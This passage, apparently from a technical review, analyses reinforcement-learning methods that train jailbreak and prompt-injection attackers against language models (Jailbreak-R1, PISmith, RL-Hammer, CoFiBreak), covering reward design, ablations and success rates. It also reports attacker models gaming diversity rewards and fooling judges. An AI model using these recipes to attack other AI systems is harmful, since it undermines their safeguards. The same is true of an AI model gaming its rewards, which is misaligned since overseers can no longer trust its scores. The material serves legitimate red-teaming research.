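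SEMA's reward depends partly on how well the target's last reply matches the original goal. Without that part, attacks drifted and the average success rate on three targets fell from 67.5 to 50.4 percent, even though the targets refused less often. In a more extreme test, the attacker earned a reward whenever the target didn't refuse. It learned to ask harmless questions, which the target always answered but which never achieved the goal.

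The effect of missing strategies is harder to isolate, because example attacks also show the attacker how to stay on goal, and fine-tuning on many of them makes it refuse less. They may teach formatting too. In *PsychJail*, Feng, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained an attacker that uses persuasion over several messages. When they removed its supervised stage, success fell from 93.0 to 66.5 percent, by far the largest drop in their ablations. But the attacker must write an analysis, the name of a persuasion technique and a message in a fixed format at every turn, and one formatting error forfeits all credit for success. They attribute most of the drop to such errors, which wasted the early attempts. The examples were also not chosen for success, so the drop is weak evidence for the value of knowing strategies that work.

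### The three stages of Jailbreak-R1

For the cold start, Guo and colleagues took jailbreaks that the WildTeaming project had mined from the internet. They discarded very long ones and any that strayed from their goals, then used clustering to pick 2,000 that differed as much as possible. They had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, apply the human strategies in these examples to other goals, writing a plan and then an attack in its own words each time. They then fine-tuned the same model on the results.

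The next stage is a warm-up with GRPO, in which the target plays no part. Guo and colleagues' classifier for drifting attacks, which they trained on GPT-4's judgments, decides which attacks earn a reward:

$$R_{\text{warm}}(y)=\begin{cases}1+d(y) & \text{if the attack matches the goal}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where *d*(*y*) ranks the attack by how much it differs from the other on-goal attacks in its group, from 0 for the least different to 1 for the most. The ranking averages Self-BLEU and cosine similarity.

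Suppose two of six attacks drift from the goal. The rewards are then 0, 0, 1, 1.33, 1.67 and 2, and the advantages are −1.30, −1.30, 0, 0.43, 0.87 and 1.30. Training discourages the two that drifted and encourages the most unusual of the other four most strongly. Because the reward doesn't yet depend on whether attacks succeed, the attacker can learn from nearly every group, however well defended the target is.

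Because the variety reward depends on rank, six near-copies earn the same total as six completely different attacks. A rising reward in this stage is therefore no evidence of rising variety. The ranking also covers only one group at a time. Like Casper and colleagues' batch-based reward, it doesn't discourage an attacker from reusing the same six strategies for every goal.

In the last stage, the attacker trains against three weakened copies of the target, starting with the weakest. A failed attack earns 0, however original it is, and a successful one earns 1 plus a variety reward, *d*(*y*). But GRPO's scaling cancels the variety reward when only one attack in a group works. In a group of six, that attack gets an advantage of +2.24 whether its reward is 1 or 2. When all six work, variety alone determines the advantages, which run from −1.46 for the least different attack to +1.46 for the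 most. The variety reward therefore depends on frequent success, which the weakened copies help to provide.

To test the copies' contribution, Guo and colleagues trained an attacker directly against the intact target after the cold start and warm-up. Its reward never rose steadily, whereas Jailbreak-R1's did. This experiment compares reward curves from different targets rather than finished attackers on the same test, so it doesn't show how much the copies improve the final success rate. It does suggest that, even with 2,000 examples, the attacker succeeded too rarely against the intact target to learn from it.

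### With and without the examples

Guo and colleagues tested both versions on eight models, using goals from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests. Higher diversity scores mean more variety.

| Target | ASR, with examples | ASR, Zero | Diversity, with examples | Diversity, Zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 76.5% | 71.0% | 0.978 | 0.869 |
| GPT-4o | 62.0% | 53.5% | 0.987 | 0.863 |
| Claude-3.5 | 36.0% | 31.0% | 0.983 | 0.837 |
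| Gemini-2.0 | 47.0% | 30.5% | 0.987 | 0.870 |
| Llama2-7B | 65.5% | 53.0% | 0.970 | 0.862 |
| Llama3-8B | 58.5% | 42.0% | 0.956 | 0.882 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.5% | 76.0% | 0.974 | 0.861 |
| Vicuna-7B | 89.5% | 91.5% | 0.968 | 0.871 |

Jailbreak-R1 reports an average success rate of 65.2 percent with the examples and 55.9 percent without them. Average diversity was about 0.98 with them and 0.86 without. The paper calls the drop in success marginal and the drop in diversity significant, but in relative terms success fell by 14 percent and diversity by 11 percent. It also gives no formula for the diversity score, so it is hard to judge how large the difference in diversity is. AutoDAN-Turbo, which builds a library of strategies through prompting, averaged 0.92 for diversity and scored higher on every target than the version trained without examples.

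Zero had seen no attack examples, but its average success rate was still higher than that of every earlier method in the comparison, including AutoDAN-Turbo at 52.3 percent. It also beat the full version on Vicuna-7B by two percentage points. The rates are all multiples of half a point, which fits a test of 200 goals, so Zero's lead on Vicuna-7B is about four goals and could easily be chance.

Zero also needed fewer attempts per success, averaging 1.72 to the full version's 2.05, with a limit of five. But the average seems to leave out the goals that an attacker never achieved, since counting each of those as five attempts would have given the full version an average of at least 2.4. An attacker that also achieves harder goals can therefore look less efficient. For example, if the full version averaged 1.72 attempts on as many goals as Zero achieved, and about four on the additional goals,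 its overall average would be about 2.05. An attacker with little variety would also tend to succeed early or not at all, because its later attempts resemble its first.

### How much of the difference comes from knowledge

Guo and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning without prior knowledge tends to converge on local optima. However, Zero keeps the warm-up, the variety reward and the weakened copies, so it isn't plain reinforcement learning. In one way this strengthens the comparison, because Zero's warm-up already discourages refusals and drifting attacks, so the examples are more likely to be adding knowledge of strategies.

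The claim about convergence has less support. An attacker can end up with little variety because training narrowed it or because it never had much. Guo and colleagues' results by stage suggest that the starting point mattered a great deal. The cold start substantially raised both success and diversity. Later training, overall, increased success but reduced diversity. Omitting the warm-up made the finished attacker slightly less diverse. Much of Jailbreak-R1's variety therefore seems to have come from human jailbreaks that Guo and colleagues chose for their differences. Reinforcement learning preserved most of that variety but may not have added much.

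Jailbreak-R1 reports no repeated training runs and no error bars. The full version won on seven of eight targets, but all eight tests used the same two trained attackers, so they cannot show how much the results would vary between training runs. Another run could give different results because chance can determine which strategies an attacker keeps, as in the worked example.

HarmBench also supplied 397 of the goals in the collection Guo and colleagues used for training data, and they don't mention removing the test goals. Any overlap probably matters more when comparing Jailbreak-R1 with other methods than with Zero, since Zero and the full version both trained on the collection. The full version may have had some extra exposure through its cold start.

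Other groups have since tested Jailbreak-R1 as a baseline and got very different results. On Llama-3.1-8B, again with HarmBench goals, Feng, Liu and colleagues measured a success rate of 21.4 percent with one attempt per goal, while Feng, Wu and colleagues measured 50.8 percent. The gap may be partly due to different numbers of attempts and different thresholds for counting a reply as harmful. *CoFiBreak* (2026), which also retested Jailbreak-R1, classifies Jailbreak-R1's variety reward as rewarding varied content, not varied strategies.

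The SEMA tests are good evidence that the variety is useful. Against GPT-4.1-mini, Jailbreak-R1 succeeded on 15.1 percent of goals with one attempt but on 93.5 percent with 50. An attacker that kept repeating one strategy would probably have gained much less from the extra attempts. The tests didn't include Zero, so they can't show how much of the gain depends on the examples.

### Planning an attack before writing it

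Jailbreak-R1 writes a plan before each attack. Guo and colleagues found that prompting the base model to plan did not improve its attacks, but after imitation training, attackers that planned did considerably better than those that didn't.

One explanation is that a plan is useful only if the model knows strategies to choose from. Another is that imitation training taught the model to follow its plans. The model had written the example plans while seeing the finished attacks, so the plans probably matched the attacks unusually well. Guo and colleagues' experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations.

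PsychJail offers some evidence that an attacker can learn to follow its plans more closely. Two language models judged whether each message used the persuasion technique the attacker had named. Both agreed that it did in 78.3 percent of the example messages they checked, and in 85.7 percent of messages after reinforcement learning. Most of the improvement was in the opening message, which was also where most of the successful attacks worked.

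### Choosing from a library

Researchers can also supply attack knowledge without training the language model that writes the attacks. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (Zymet, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses a library of about 50,000 harmful requests and 13,000 descriptions of tactics from WildTeaming, the project that also supplied Jailbreak-R1's examples. For each attack, a small neural network picks a request and a tactic, and an off-the-shelf language model turns the pair into an attack. Reinforcement learning trains only the small network, which has about 2,200 weights in this setup.

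The network is a contextual bandit, an algorithm that repeatedly chooses an option, observes the reward and learns which kinds of options do well. At each step it takes 500 random pairs, estimates each pair's chance of success and how uncertain that estimate is, and draws a random score from the resulting range. The highest-scoring pair goes to the attacker. Pairs with very uncertain estimates have wide ranges, so they sometimes draw high scores and are tried. Once a pair has succeeded, the program blocks it from further use, so the network has to find other pairs like it.

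Zymet and colleagues compared random choice with two settings of the bandit, one that explores more and one that mostly exploits what has worked. Each run made 10,000 attempts. Similarity in the table is the average cosine similarity between successful attacks, so lower values mean more varied attacks.

| Target | Random: ASR | Random: similarity | Exploring: ASR | Exploring: similarity | Exploiting: ASR | Exploiting: similarity |
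|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.2% | 0.271 | 36.3% | 0.270 | 56.7% | 0.336 |
| Llama-3-70B | 8.8% | 0.262 | 15.5% | 0.265 | 45.0% | 0.352 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.3% | 0.266 | 24.7% | 0.269 | 55.8% | 0.353 |

The exploring bandit succeeded more often than random choice with almost no loss of variety. The exploiting bandit succeeded about five times as often as random choice on Llama-3-70B, but its attacks were more alike, especially in their requests. Its 4,500 successes against that model used 2,933 different tactics but only 1,052 different requests. The number of tactics overstates the variety of strategies, though, because many of the descriptions are similar. When Zymet and colleagues clustered the exploring bandit's successful tactics against the same model, they found nine families.

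A library makes rare success less of a problem, because even choosing tactics at random worked 8.8 percent of the time on the hardest of the three targets. It also lets a safety team track which known tactics it has tried. But the bandit can only choose and combine tactics that people have already documented. Zymet and colleagues acknowledge that trial-and-error methods may find unrecorded tactics, although they note that earlier methods of this kind found only a few dozen.

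### Practice instead of examples

*Secure Tug-of-War (SecTOW)* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses "cold start" for a different remedy, in which the attacker first practices on an easier opponent. An attacker and a defender that both read images and text take turns training against each other. The attacker's cold start is a short period of GRPO against a model that has not yet had any defensive training, while the defender's is supervised training on examples.

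In an ablation, Dai and colleagues removed both cold starts but kept the total number of training steps about the same. The success rate of attacks against the finished defender rose from 0.6 to 9.3 percent on the JailBreakV-28k benchmark and from 3.0 to 42.0 percent on MM-SafetyBench. They take this as evidence that early training stalls when rewards are too rare.

The result is weak evidence about what the attacker needed to know, because the ablation removed the cold start from both models and measured only the defender. The defender's cold start had a large effect. After that supervised training alone, attacks succeeded 12.0 and 42.8 percent of the time, close to the final rates without either cold start. The loss could therefore come from an attacker that learned too little, a defender that rarely refused and so had few refusals to reinforce, or both.

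In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that practice can replace example attacks. They trained prompt-injection attackers against recent OpenAI models. Training directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or GPT-5.6-Terra produced no successful attacks. When they instead trained one attacker against GPT-5-nano, Luna and Terra in turn, without adding example attacks, its ASR@10 reached 93.8 percent on Luna and 45.0 percent on Terra.

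The order of targets was crucial. ASR@10 was only 1.4 percent on Luna when training started with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano, and only 1.6 percent on Terra when training went straight from GPT-5-nano to Terra. Practice on one target helps only if the attacker learns something that sometimes works on the next. Training on example attacks doesn't require such a sequence, but someone must already know attacks worth imitating.

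### Whether examples confine the search

If a cold start in the worked example teaches A and B until each makes up 30 percent of the attacks, but its examples leave out C, the best strategy, the success rate rises from 0.5 percent to 51 percent. About 97 percent of groups of six then contain both successes and failures. The attacker still doesn't learn C, but the examples do little to cause this because it would hardly ever have tried C without them. If the examples did include C and raised it to one attack in a thousand, the attacker would write it about six times in 6,000 attempts, and rewards could then reinforce it.

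The greater risk is that the attacker stops using strategies that it already used occasionally but that the examples omit. Supervised training shifts probability toward the strategies in the examples. If the cold-started model then serves as the reference model, as in PsychJail, the KL penalty discourages the attacker from returning to the omitted strategies.

PsychJail's results fit this concern. Its prompt and examples used a fixed list of 40 persuasion techniques, but during reinforcement learning the attacker could name any technique. In 9,663 messages, it never named one outside the list, and it never used 13 of the 40. Successful attacks were concentrated in even fewer techniques, with an entropy of 1.08 to 1.78 bits depending on the target, which is equivalent to using about two to three and a half techniques equally often. However, the list stayed in the attacker's prompt throughout,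 so the examples may not be what limited the attacker to it. The attacker could also have found a new approach and labeled it as a technique from the list.

DialTree, the attacker in *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (Guo, Oroojlooy and colleagues, 2025), provides contrary evidence. Its cold start used 397 conversations, mainly to reduce refusals and teach a format. During reinforcement learning, it tried several messages at each turn of a conversation, and the paper reports that the attacker found strategies absent from its training data. A small set of examples may leave more room for exploration than a large one, though DialTree's branching search could also explain the new strategies.

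DialTree also shows that reinforcement learning can erase what a cold start taught. Almost all of its attacks had the right format after supervised training, but the share with format errors grew to more than 70 percent during reinforcement learning. About 60 percent of early attempts failed, and GRPO penalized all the tokens in them, including those that mark the format. The researchers stopped failed attempts from changing the probabilities of the format tokens. Protecting a strategy this way would be harder, because no fixed set of tokens identifies it.

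None of these experiments directly tests whether training on examples limits which strategies an attacker finds. One test would be to leave a family of working strategies out of the examples, then compare how often attackers find it when trained on the remaining examples and when trained on none.

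## PISmith: repetition caused by rare success

Rare success and repetition can be parts of the same process, which Yin and colleagues measured in *PISmith*. They trained a prompt-injection attacker against Meta-SecAlign-8B, which its developers had fine-tuned to ignore injected instructions. The attacker, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, trained on 100 question-answering tasks. It went through the tasks ten times and wrote a group of 15 attacks for each task every time, so training consisted of 1,000 groups.

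With standard GRPO, including the KL penalty, the average reward stayed near zero while the attacker's entropy collapsed. Across 13 benchmarks, the trained attacker averaged an ASR@1 of 5 percent, about the same as inserting the injected instruction unchanged (4 percent), and an ASR@10 of 13 percent. If each attempt had an independent 5 percent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once on 40 percent of goals, so the successes must have clustered on a few goals. Near-identical attempts could explain this, but so could differences in how hard the goals are.

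### How a few successes end the search

If 0.5 percent of attacks succeeded, as in the worked example, only about 72 of the 1,000 groups would contain a success. Most updates from those groups would strongly favor a single text. Yin and colleagues argue that the attacker overfits to the patterns in these few texts, so its next attempts resemble them and it finds fewer new successes. The successes it does find tend to be similar too, which narrows its attempts further. Eventually the attacks on each goal are so alike that nearly all earn the same reward, and the gradient vanishes.

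The same loop appears in other reinforcement learning. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which a search agent's entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 over 250 steps and the agent stopped exploring. In PISmith, unlike in that run, exploration ended before the attacker had found an attack that worked broadly.

Results for other targets on InjecAgent, a simpler benchmark that tests a single decision by an AI agent, support the link to rare success. Standard GRPO reached an ASR@1 of 46 and 61 percent on two targets against which prompted search often succeeded, but only 6 and 11 percent on two against which prompted search rarely succeeded.

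Missing knowledge probably played a smaller part. The attacker's prompt for the 13 benchmarks already prescribed one general approach, so the attacker mainly had to find versions of it that worked.

### Why the KL penalty doesn't prevent collapse

A penalty for moving away from the reference model might seem to protect variety. Yin and colleagues explain why it isn't enough by splitting the divergence into two terms:

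$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=-\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta)+\mathcal{H}(\pi_\theta,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

The first term is minus the attacker's entropy. The second is the cross-entropy, the average of −log π<sub>ref</sub>(*y*) over the attacker's attacks, which is large when the reference model would rarely produce them. Reducing the divergence therefore encourages variety, but it also pulls the attacker toward a general-purpose model that lacks knowledge of effective attacks.

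Strategy C in the worked example shows how strong this pull can be. The reference model writes a C attack once in a trillion attempts, so an attacker that wrote only C attacks would diverge from it by at least log 10<sup>12</sup>, or 27.6. At β = 0.04, the penalty would be at least 1.1, more than the reward of 1 for a successful attack.

The decomposition shows that the penalty has a drawback, but the penalty also pulls a collapsed attacker back toward the more varied reference model. A stronger penalty might have preserved more variety in PISmith's baseline, though Hong and colleagues found that strengthening it greatly reduces success.

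Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails*, tested the penalty separately by training RL-Hammer, a prompt-injection attacker based on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with several values of β. Setting β = 0 led to nearly perfect rewards. Larger values gave lower rewards, and even β = 0.01 left the attacker at a noticeably worse solution. This is good evidence that the penalty holds back learning, but the test did not measure variety. *Heads of Security* (2026), a paper on a defense against prompt injection, also set β to zero when it trained attackers with the RL-Hammer recipe.

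The penalty also helps keep text coherent. Wen and colleagues found that most attacks stayed readable without it, since the attacker started out as a fluent language model, but some grew extremely long and repetitive or turned into gibberish. To prevent this, they rewarded an attack only if it succeeded and the attacker had enclosed it in a pair of markers. When they gave a separate reward for the markers, the attacker learned to produce them and neglected the attack, even though the reward was small.

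A format rule can stop runaway text, but it doesn't require an attack to make sense. One of PISmith's published attacks is absurd as a whole, although its sentences are grammatical. This matters little when testing whether a defense can fail, but it matters more if the attacks are supposed to resemble what a real adversary would write.

Researchers can also change the penalty instead of dropping it. *The Choice of Divergence* (2025) tested alternatives in mathematics and programming, including forward KL, which becomes large when the trained model stops producing something that the reference model produces. Forward KL improved accuracy with one attempt and with many. In the worked example, it would help protect strategy B, but it would also protect the 99.4 percent of attacks that never work.

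### An entropy bonus with a floor

Yin and colleagues dropped the cross-entropy term and kept the entropy term as a bonus. For texts of a fixed length, this bonus is equivalent to a KL penalty toward a model that chooses every token uniformly at random, because such a model gives every text the same probability. A plain entropy bonus would therefore push the attacker toward incoherent text early in training, when rewards offer little guidance.

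Their bonus applies only when entropy falls below 0.5. If that figure is an average per token in natural-log units, it corresponds to choosing among about 1.6 equally likely tokens. The weight on the bonus also depends on the average reward, *r̄*:

$$\lambda_E(\bar r)=0.001+0.009\times\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\right)$$

The weight is 0.01 when every attack fails and falls to 0.001 once half of them succeed. This pushes the attacker to explore most when it has the fewest successes to learn from and, once successes are common, lets it concentrate on the attacks that work.

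### Extra weight on rare successes

Restoring exploration didn't fully solve the problem, because the attacker still learned slowly from its few successes. Yin and colleagues argue that failures dominate the gradient while giving little guidance about how to succeed. They multiply the advantage of each successful attack by

$$w(\bar r)=1+4\times\max\!\left(0,\;\frac{0.5-\bar r}{0.5}\right)$$

and leave the advantages of failed attacks unchanged. In a group of 15 with one success, the success normally has an advantage of +3.74 and each failure has −0.27. The multiplier is about 4.5, which raises the success to +16.7.

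Without the multiplier, the failures together weigh as much as the success, as in the worked example. The multiplier makes the success outweigh the failures, so the update mostly moves toward the attack that worked. It probably also keeps the entropy bonus, which is strongest when success is rare, from overwhelming the learning signal from the success.

The ablation tested each change alone, using the average ASR@1 on the same 13 benchmarks.

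| Version | ASR@1 |
|---|---|
| Standard GRPO | 5% |
| Extra weight on successes only | 9% |
| Entropy bonus only | 57% |
| Both (PISmith) | 87% |

Adding the bonus to the version with extra weight raised success from 9 to 87 percent. This is stronger evidence that lost exploration caused the failure than the training curves are, because the researchers changed exploration directly. The extra weight raised success by 30 percentage points when the bonus was present but made little difference without it. The full method has no KL penalty, so the version without the bonus presumably had none either. If so, removing the penalty wasn't enough to prevent the failure.

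Judge errors can't explain gains this large. Two people checked 200 of the target's replies and agreed with the judge on 196.

Research on training language models to solve math problems suggests that giving successes extra weight should make repetition worse. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) found that training only on successes made entropy drop quickly, while training only on failures kept it close to the starting model's level. *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) found the same pattern but concluded that training needs both successes and failures.

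PISmith's results are consistent with this research. ASR@1 rose from 57 percent with a maximum multiplier of 1 to 67 percent at 2 and 87 percent at 5, then fell to 20 percent at 10. Yin and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to a few successes, the problem they set out to fix. Each setting has only one reported result, so chance may explain some of the variation. Changing the entropy floor or the 0.5 reward threshold lowered ASR@1 by only 6 to 12 points.

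Yin and colleagues also compared PISmith with two methods from other areas of reinforcement learning. EPO, which keeps entropy near a steady level, reached an ASR@1 of 50 percent, while DAPO reached 14 percent. DAPO filters out groups in which every attempt earns the same reward, and they attribute its poor result to losing most of the training data. But those groups provide no reward gradient, so DAPO's lack of an entropy bonus may be just as important.

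Entropy bonuses have had mixed results elsewhere. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) found that a bonus improved reasoning and that the larger of two weights worked better. In *DyJR* (2026), average accuracy was 29.7 percent with a standard bonus and 29.8 percent without it. *DyJR* also notes that token-level entropy can't distinguish a new approach from new wording. PISmith's entropy floor has the same limitation, and *PIPETTE* found that both PISmith and RL-Hammer still converge on a few strategies.

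### RL-Hammer: training on an easy and a hard target together

Wen and colleagues dealt with rare success by making successful attacks more common. Standard GRPO reached about 60 percent success on an undefended Llama model but stayed near zero on defended models. Training on the undefended model first didn't help, because the attacker overfitted to it and then earned almost no reward on the defended one. Partway through that first stage, however, the attacker occasionally wrote attacks that also worked on the defended model.

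RL-Hammer therefore trains on both targets at once and rewards each attack by the share of targets it succeeds on. Apart from its scale, this is Auto-RT's reward with added credit for attacks that work only on the hard target. The easy target can be any undefended model, so a tester doesn't need to make a weakened copy of the hard one.

In an ablation, rewards on the hard target stayed near zero when the attacker trained on that target alone, but became high when it trained on both targets. The trained attackers succeeded at least 72 percent of the time on each of the seven defended or commercial models they had trained against. The same language model without training succeeded no more than 3 percent of the time on any of them.

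In Yin and colleagues' comparison on the 13 benchmarks, RL-Hammer used about twice as many training queries as PISmith but had an ASR@1 of 48 percent, compared with PISmith's 87 percent. They suspect that the easy and hard targets give conflicting signals. This is plausible, because an attack that works only on the easy target still earns a reward, as in the example of attack X. The difference was much smaller on InjecAgent, where RL-Hammer reached 86 percent or higher on all four targets and PISmith reached 95 percent or higher.

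Such comparisons also depend on how much training each attacker gets. *AutoDojo* (2026), a benchmark for defenses, first gave both attackers the same budget as its own attack, then trained them on their published schedules. Both improved against nearly every defense, PISmith substantially.

### Diversity rewards that the attacker gamed

Each RL-Hammer attacker tended to settle on one pattern for every goal. Wen and colleagues note that a tester could discard the trained attacker and reuse the text it had learned to put before and after each instruction as a template. Different training runs produced different patterns, so a tester could get more variety by training several attackers, but each would require a separate training run.

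They then added diversity rewards to see whether a single attacker could vary its attacks. In the table, lower similarity means more variety. The fourth column shows how often a language model judged that two attacks on the same goal used the same strategy.

| Diversity reward | Word overlap (BLEU) | Similarity of meaning | Judged the same strategy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.56 | 0.65 | 96% | 100% |
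| Word overlap | 0.02 | 0.72 | 63% | 100% |
| Embedding distance | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1% | 99% |
| Language-model judge | 0.32 | 0.66 | 0% | 98% |

Every reward improved the measure it targeted, with almost no loss of attack success. But when the researchers read the attacks, they found the same underlying strategy throughout. The attacker reduced word overlap by changing capitalization and phrasing, but its attacks became more similar in meaning. It increased embedding distance by putting an irrelevant question before the same injection. The language model used to compare strategies also mistook this change for a new strategy, so a low similarity score from such a judge is weak evidence of variety.

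### Repetition when success is common

The RL-Hammer diversity experiment also suggests that an attacker can become repetitive even when success isn't rare. The attacker in that experiment converged on one strategy. Its target appears to have been the undefended Llama model, since unmodified instructions succeeded 31 percent of the time against both. The untrained attacker succeeded against that model 25 percent of the time, so about 90 percent of groups of eight attempts would have contained both successes and failures from the start.

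*Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) tracks the loss of variety in attacks during training. The attacker, a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, wrote 16 jailbreaks for each goal and trained with GRPO, a success-only reward and a KL weight of 0.005. In three runs, groups with only one success supplied 45 to 66 percent of the positive advantage over the first three updates, but only 2 to 8 percent over the last three. Variety kept falling despite this drop, though Tava cautions that the early updates may have had a lasting influence.

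In a separate run against a fixed target, the average embedding distance between attacks on the same goal, a measure of their variety, fell to about half its starting value after 12 updates to the attacker. By then, 61 percent of attacks succeeded. When the target also trained, variety fell later but ended at about the same level. The exact timing is uncertain because Tava ran each setup only once, and two runs had already diverged by the second update even though their settings were identical until then.

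In all 72 updates from the three earlier runs, the successful attacks were more alike than the attacks as a whole. In the fixed-target run, 80 to 92 percent of attacks eventually began with the same four words. Late in that run, attacks with the most common opening succeeded 60 percent of the time, compared with 47 percent for attacks with other openings. The attacker had largely stopped using alternatives that still often worked, as with strategies A and B in the worked example.

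## CoFiBreak: separating how an attack works from what it asks for

*Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested PISmith's entropy bonus on jailbreak attackers that tended to settle on a few ways of framing a request. The bonus slightly improved variety but was hard to tune. Another method kept token entropy steady, but the attacker's dominant strategy stayed the same. The paper concluded that the reward probably has to measure strategies directly, for example by comparing each attack's strategy with the others in its GRPO group. A few months later, CoFiBreak used a reward of this kind.

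### What embedding distance measures

In *CoFiBreak*, Song, Liu and colleagues tested how much an attack's embedding reflects its strategy. They had a language model combine each of 50 harmful goals with each of several known strategies, then compared the resulting prompts. With one embedding model and one list of strategies, prompts that shared both goal and strategy had an average cosine similarity of 0.717. Prompts with the same goal but different strategies averaged 0.649, while prompts with the same strategy but different goals averaged 0.347. Changing the goal lowered similarity more than five times as much as changing the strategy. In the other three combinations of embedding model and strategy list, the ratio was about two to three.

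Song and colleagues found that this greatly inflated the diversity score of ADV-LLM, a trained attacker. The average embedding distance between its attacks on AdvBench, a standard set of 520 harmful requests, was 0.305. It fell to 0.004 after they removed information about the goals from the embeddings, so nearly all of the apparent variety had come from the list of goals.

How strongly the goal dominates embedding distance depends on the attacks and the embedding model. In the experiments in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), an untrained attacker's prompts for different goals were only about 10 percent farther apart than its prompts for the same goal. Tava also found that long attacks tend to have more similar embeddings than short ones, and that attacks grew longer during training. By the final checks, embedding distance had fallen to 61 to 63 percent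 of its starting value in three runs, but only to 68 to 72 percent when Tava compared attacks of similar length.

*RedTopic* (2025) argues nearly the opposite, that existing measures capture wording and neglect topic, and it rewards variety of topic. This suits an attacker that chooses its own goals, because topics it never raises go untested. When the goals come from a list, the tester has already chosen the topics and wants variety in how the attacks work. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) points out that embedding distance guarantees neither variety of attack style nor variety of harm, so it is a poor measure of either.

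### An earlier answer: choose the goals first

Beutel and colleagues had separated topic from style in 2024 by choosing the goals before training the attacker. A language model generated the goals, either from a few examples or by rewriting requests from human red teamers. It also generated a criterion for judging whether an attack achieved each goal.

During training, the attacker made five consecutive attempts at each goal and could see its earlier attempts and whether they had worked. From the second attempt on, it received a reward for differing from the earlier ones. The first attempt received a higher reward for staying close to an example written for that goal, which discouraged collapse because the examples varied. Beutel and colleagues multiplied the rewards together so that the attacker couldn't neglect any of them. They also penalized length, because the attacker could make its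 attacks look different by adding arbitrary text.

The table shows their results for prompt injection on goals held out from training. Style diversity leaves out the part of each embedding that reflects the goals.

| Method | Success | Overall diversity | Style diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting without training | 2% | 0.23 | 0.78 |
| Goal-specific judges, no variety reward | 32% | 0.21 | 0.56 |
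| With reward for overall variety | 42% | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| With reward for variety of style | 35% | 0.20 | 0.62 |

Overall diversity is nearly the same for every method because they all worked through the same varied goals, but style diversity differs. The attacker rewarded for style diversity had the most of any trained attacker, though its lead is uncertain because the other two trained methods had error margins of about 0.15 across three runs.

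Only the goal-specific judge measured success here, so the successful attacks met their goals. In the jailbreak experiments, the success reward averaged the scores of the goal judge and a general moderation classifier, so an attacker could earn half of it by triggering the classifier alone. The attacker met its assigned goal 15 percent of the time without the variety reward and 3 percent of the time with it. Beutel and colleagues warn that an attacker may earn its reward by finding weaknesses in the judge instead of the target. They had some anecdotal evidence that narrower judges help, but they call the problem open.

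### CoFiBreak's rewards

CoFiBreak's attacker is a Llama-3.1-8B model that, like SEMA's, writes all its messages for a conversation in advance. It trains with GRPO, in groups of 28 attacks, against a target model of the same kind. A language-model judge rates the target's last reply on how well it matches the goal, on compliance and on detail. The attack's score, from 0 to 1, is the goal rating multiplied by the average of the other two. Only attacks that score above 0.45 and have the right format can earn diversity rewards.

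The first of these, the "coarse" reward, favors strategies that the rest of the group neglects. A language model labels every message with whichever of seven broad strategies it uses, and must quote the words that justify each label. If a conversation uses one strategy in one message and another in the remaining four, their shares are 0.2 and 0.8. Write *p<sub>ik</sub>* for the share of strategy *k* in attack *i*, and *p̄<sub>k</sub>* for its average share among the attacks above the threshold. The reward is

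$$R^{\text{strat}}_i=-\sum_k p_{ik}\log \bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_{ik}\log p_{ik}$$

The first term is large when an attack relies on strategies that are rare in the group. The second, with α set to 0.3, favors attacks that concentrate on few strategies. Song and colleagues derived the formula from the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures the spread of a whole group. They reward each attack for its own contribution to that spread, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which would cancel out a reward that was the same for every attack.

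The "fine" rewards discourage attacks that use the same persona, framing or output format. They rely on LEACE, a method that changes embeddings so that no linear classifier can tell which goal an attack had. With *v<sub>i</sub>* as the resulting vector for attack *i*, the reward within a group is

$$R^{\text{local}}_i=1-\max_{j\ne i}\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

where *j* runs over the other attacks above the threshold. A second fine reward compares each attack with its 16 nearest neighbors from recent training steps, whatever their goals. The stored attacks go back at most 15 steps, and the program clears them whenever it updates the goal-removal method, every 20 steps. An attacker can therefore return to old material later without losing reward.

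Song and colleagues argue that ordinary embedding distance within a group mostly measures topic. But all the attacks in a group have the same goal. Suppose each embedding consists of a goal component of size *a*, identical for every attack, and a remainder in the direction of *v<sub>i</sub>*. The similarity of two attacks is then

$$a^2+(1-a^2)\cos(v_i,v_j)$$

If all the attacks in a group express the goal equally strongly, removing the goal stretches every distance between them by the same factor, and standardizing the rewards cancels the effect. Within a group, removing the goal should therefore matter mainly when some attacks express it more weakly than others, because ordinary distance would reward them for drifting from the goal. It matters more when comparing new attacks with earlier ones, because an attack could otherwise look original just because it had a new goal.

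The program standardizes each reward separately and combines the advantages:

$$A_i=A^{\text{success}}_i+0.7\,A^{\text{strat}}_i+0.21\,A^{\text{local}}_i+0.21\,A^{\text{global}}_i$$

Attacks below the threshold get a diversity advantage of zero. For the others, the program divides by the standard deviation or by a fixed minimum, whichever is larger. The minimum prevents GRPO's scaling from turning tiny differences in variety into large advantages.

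### Six attacks worked by hand

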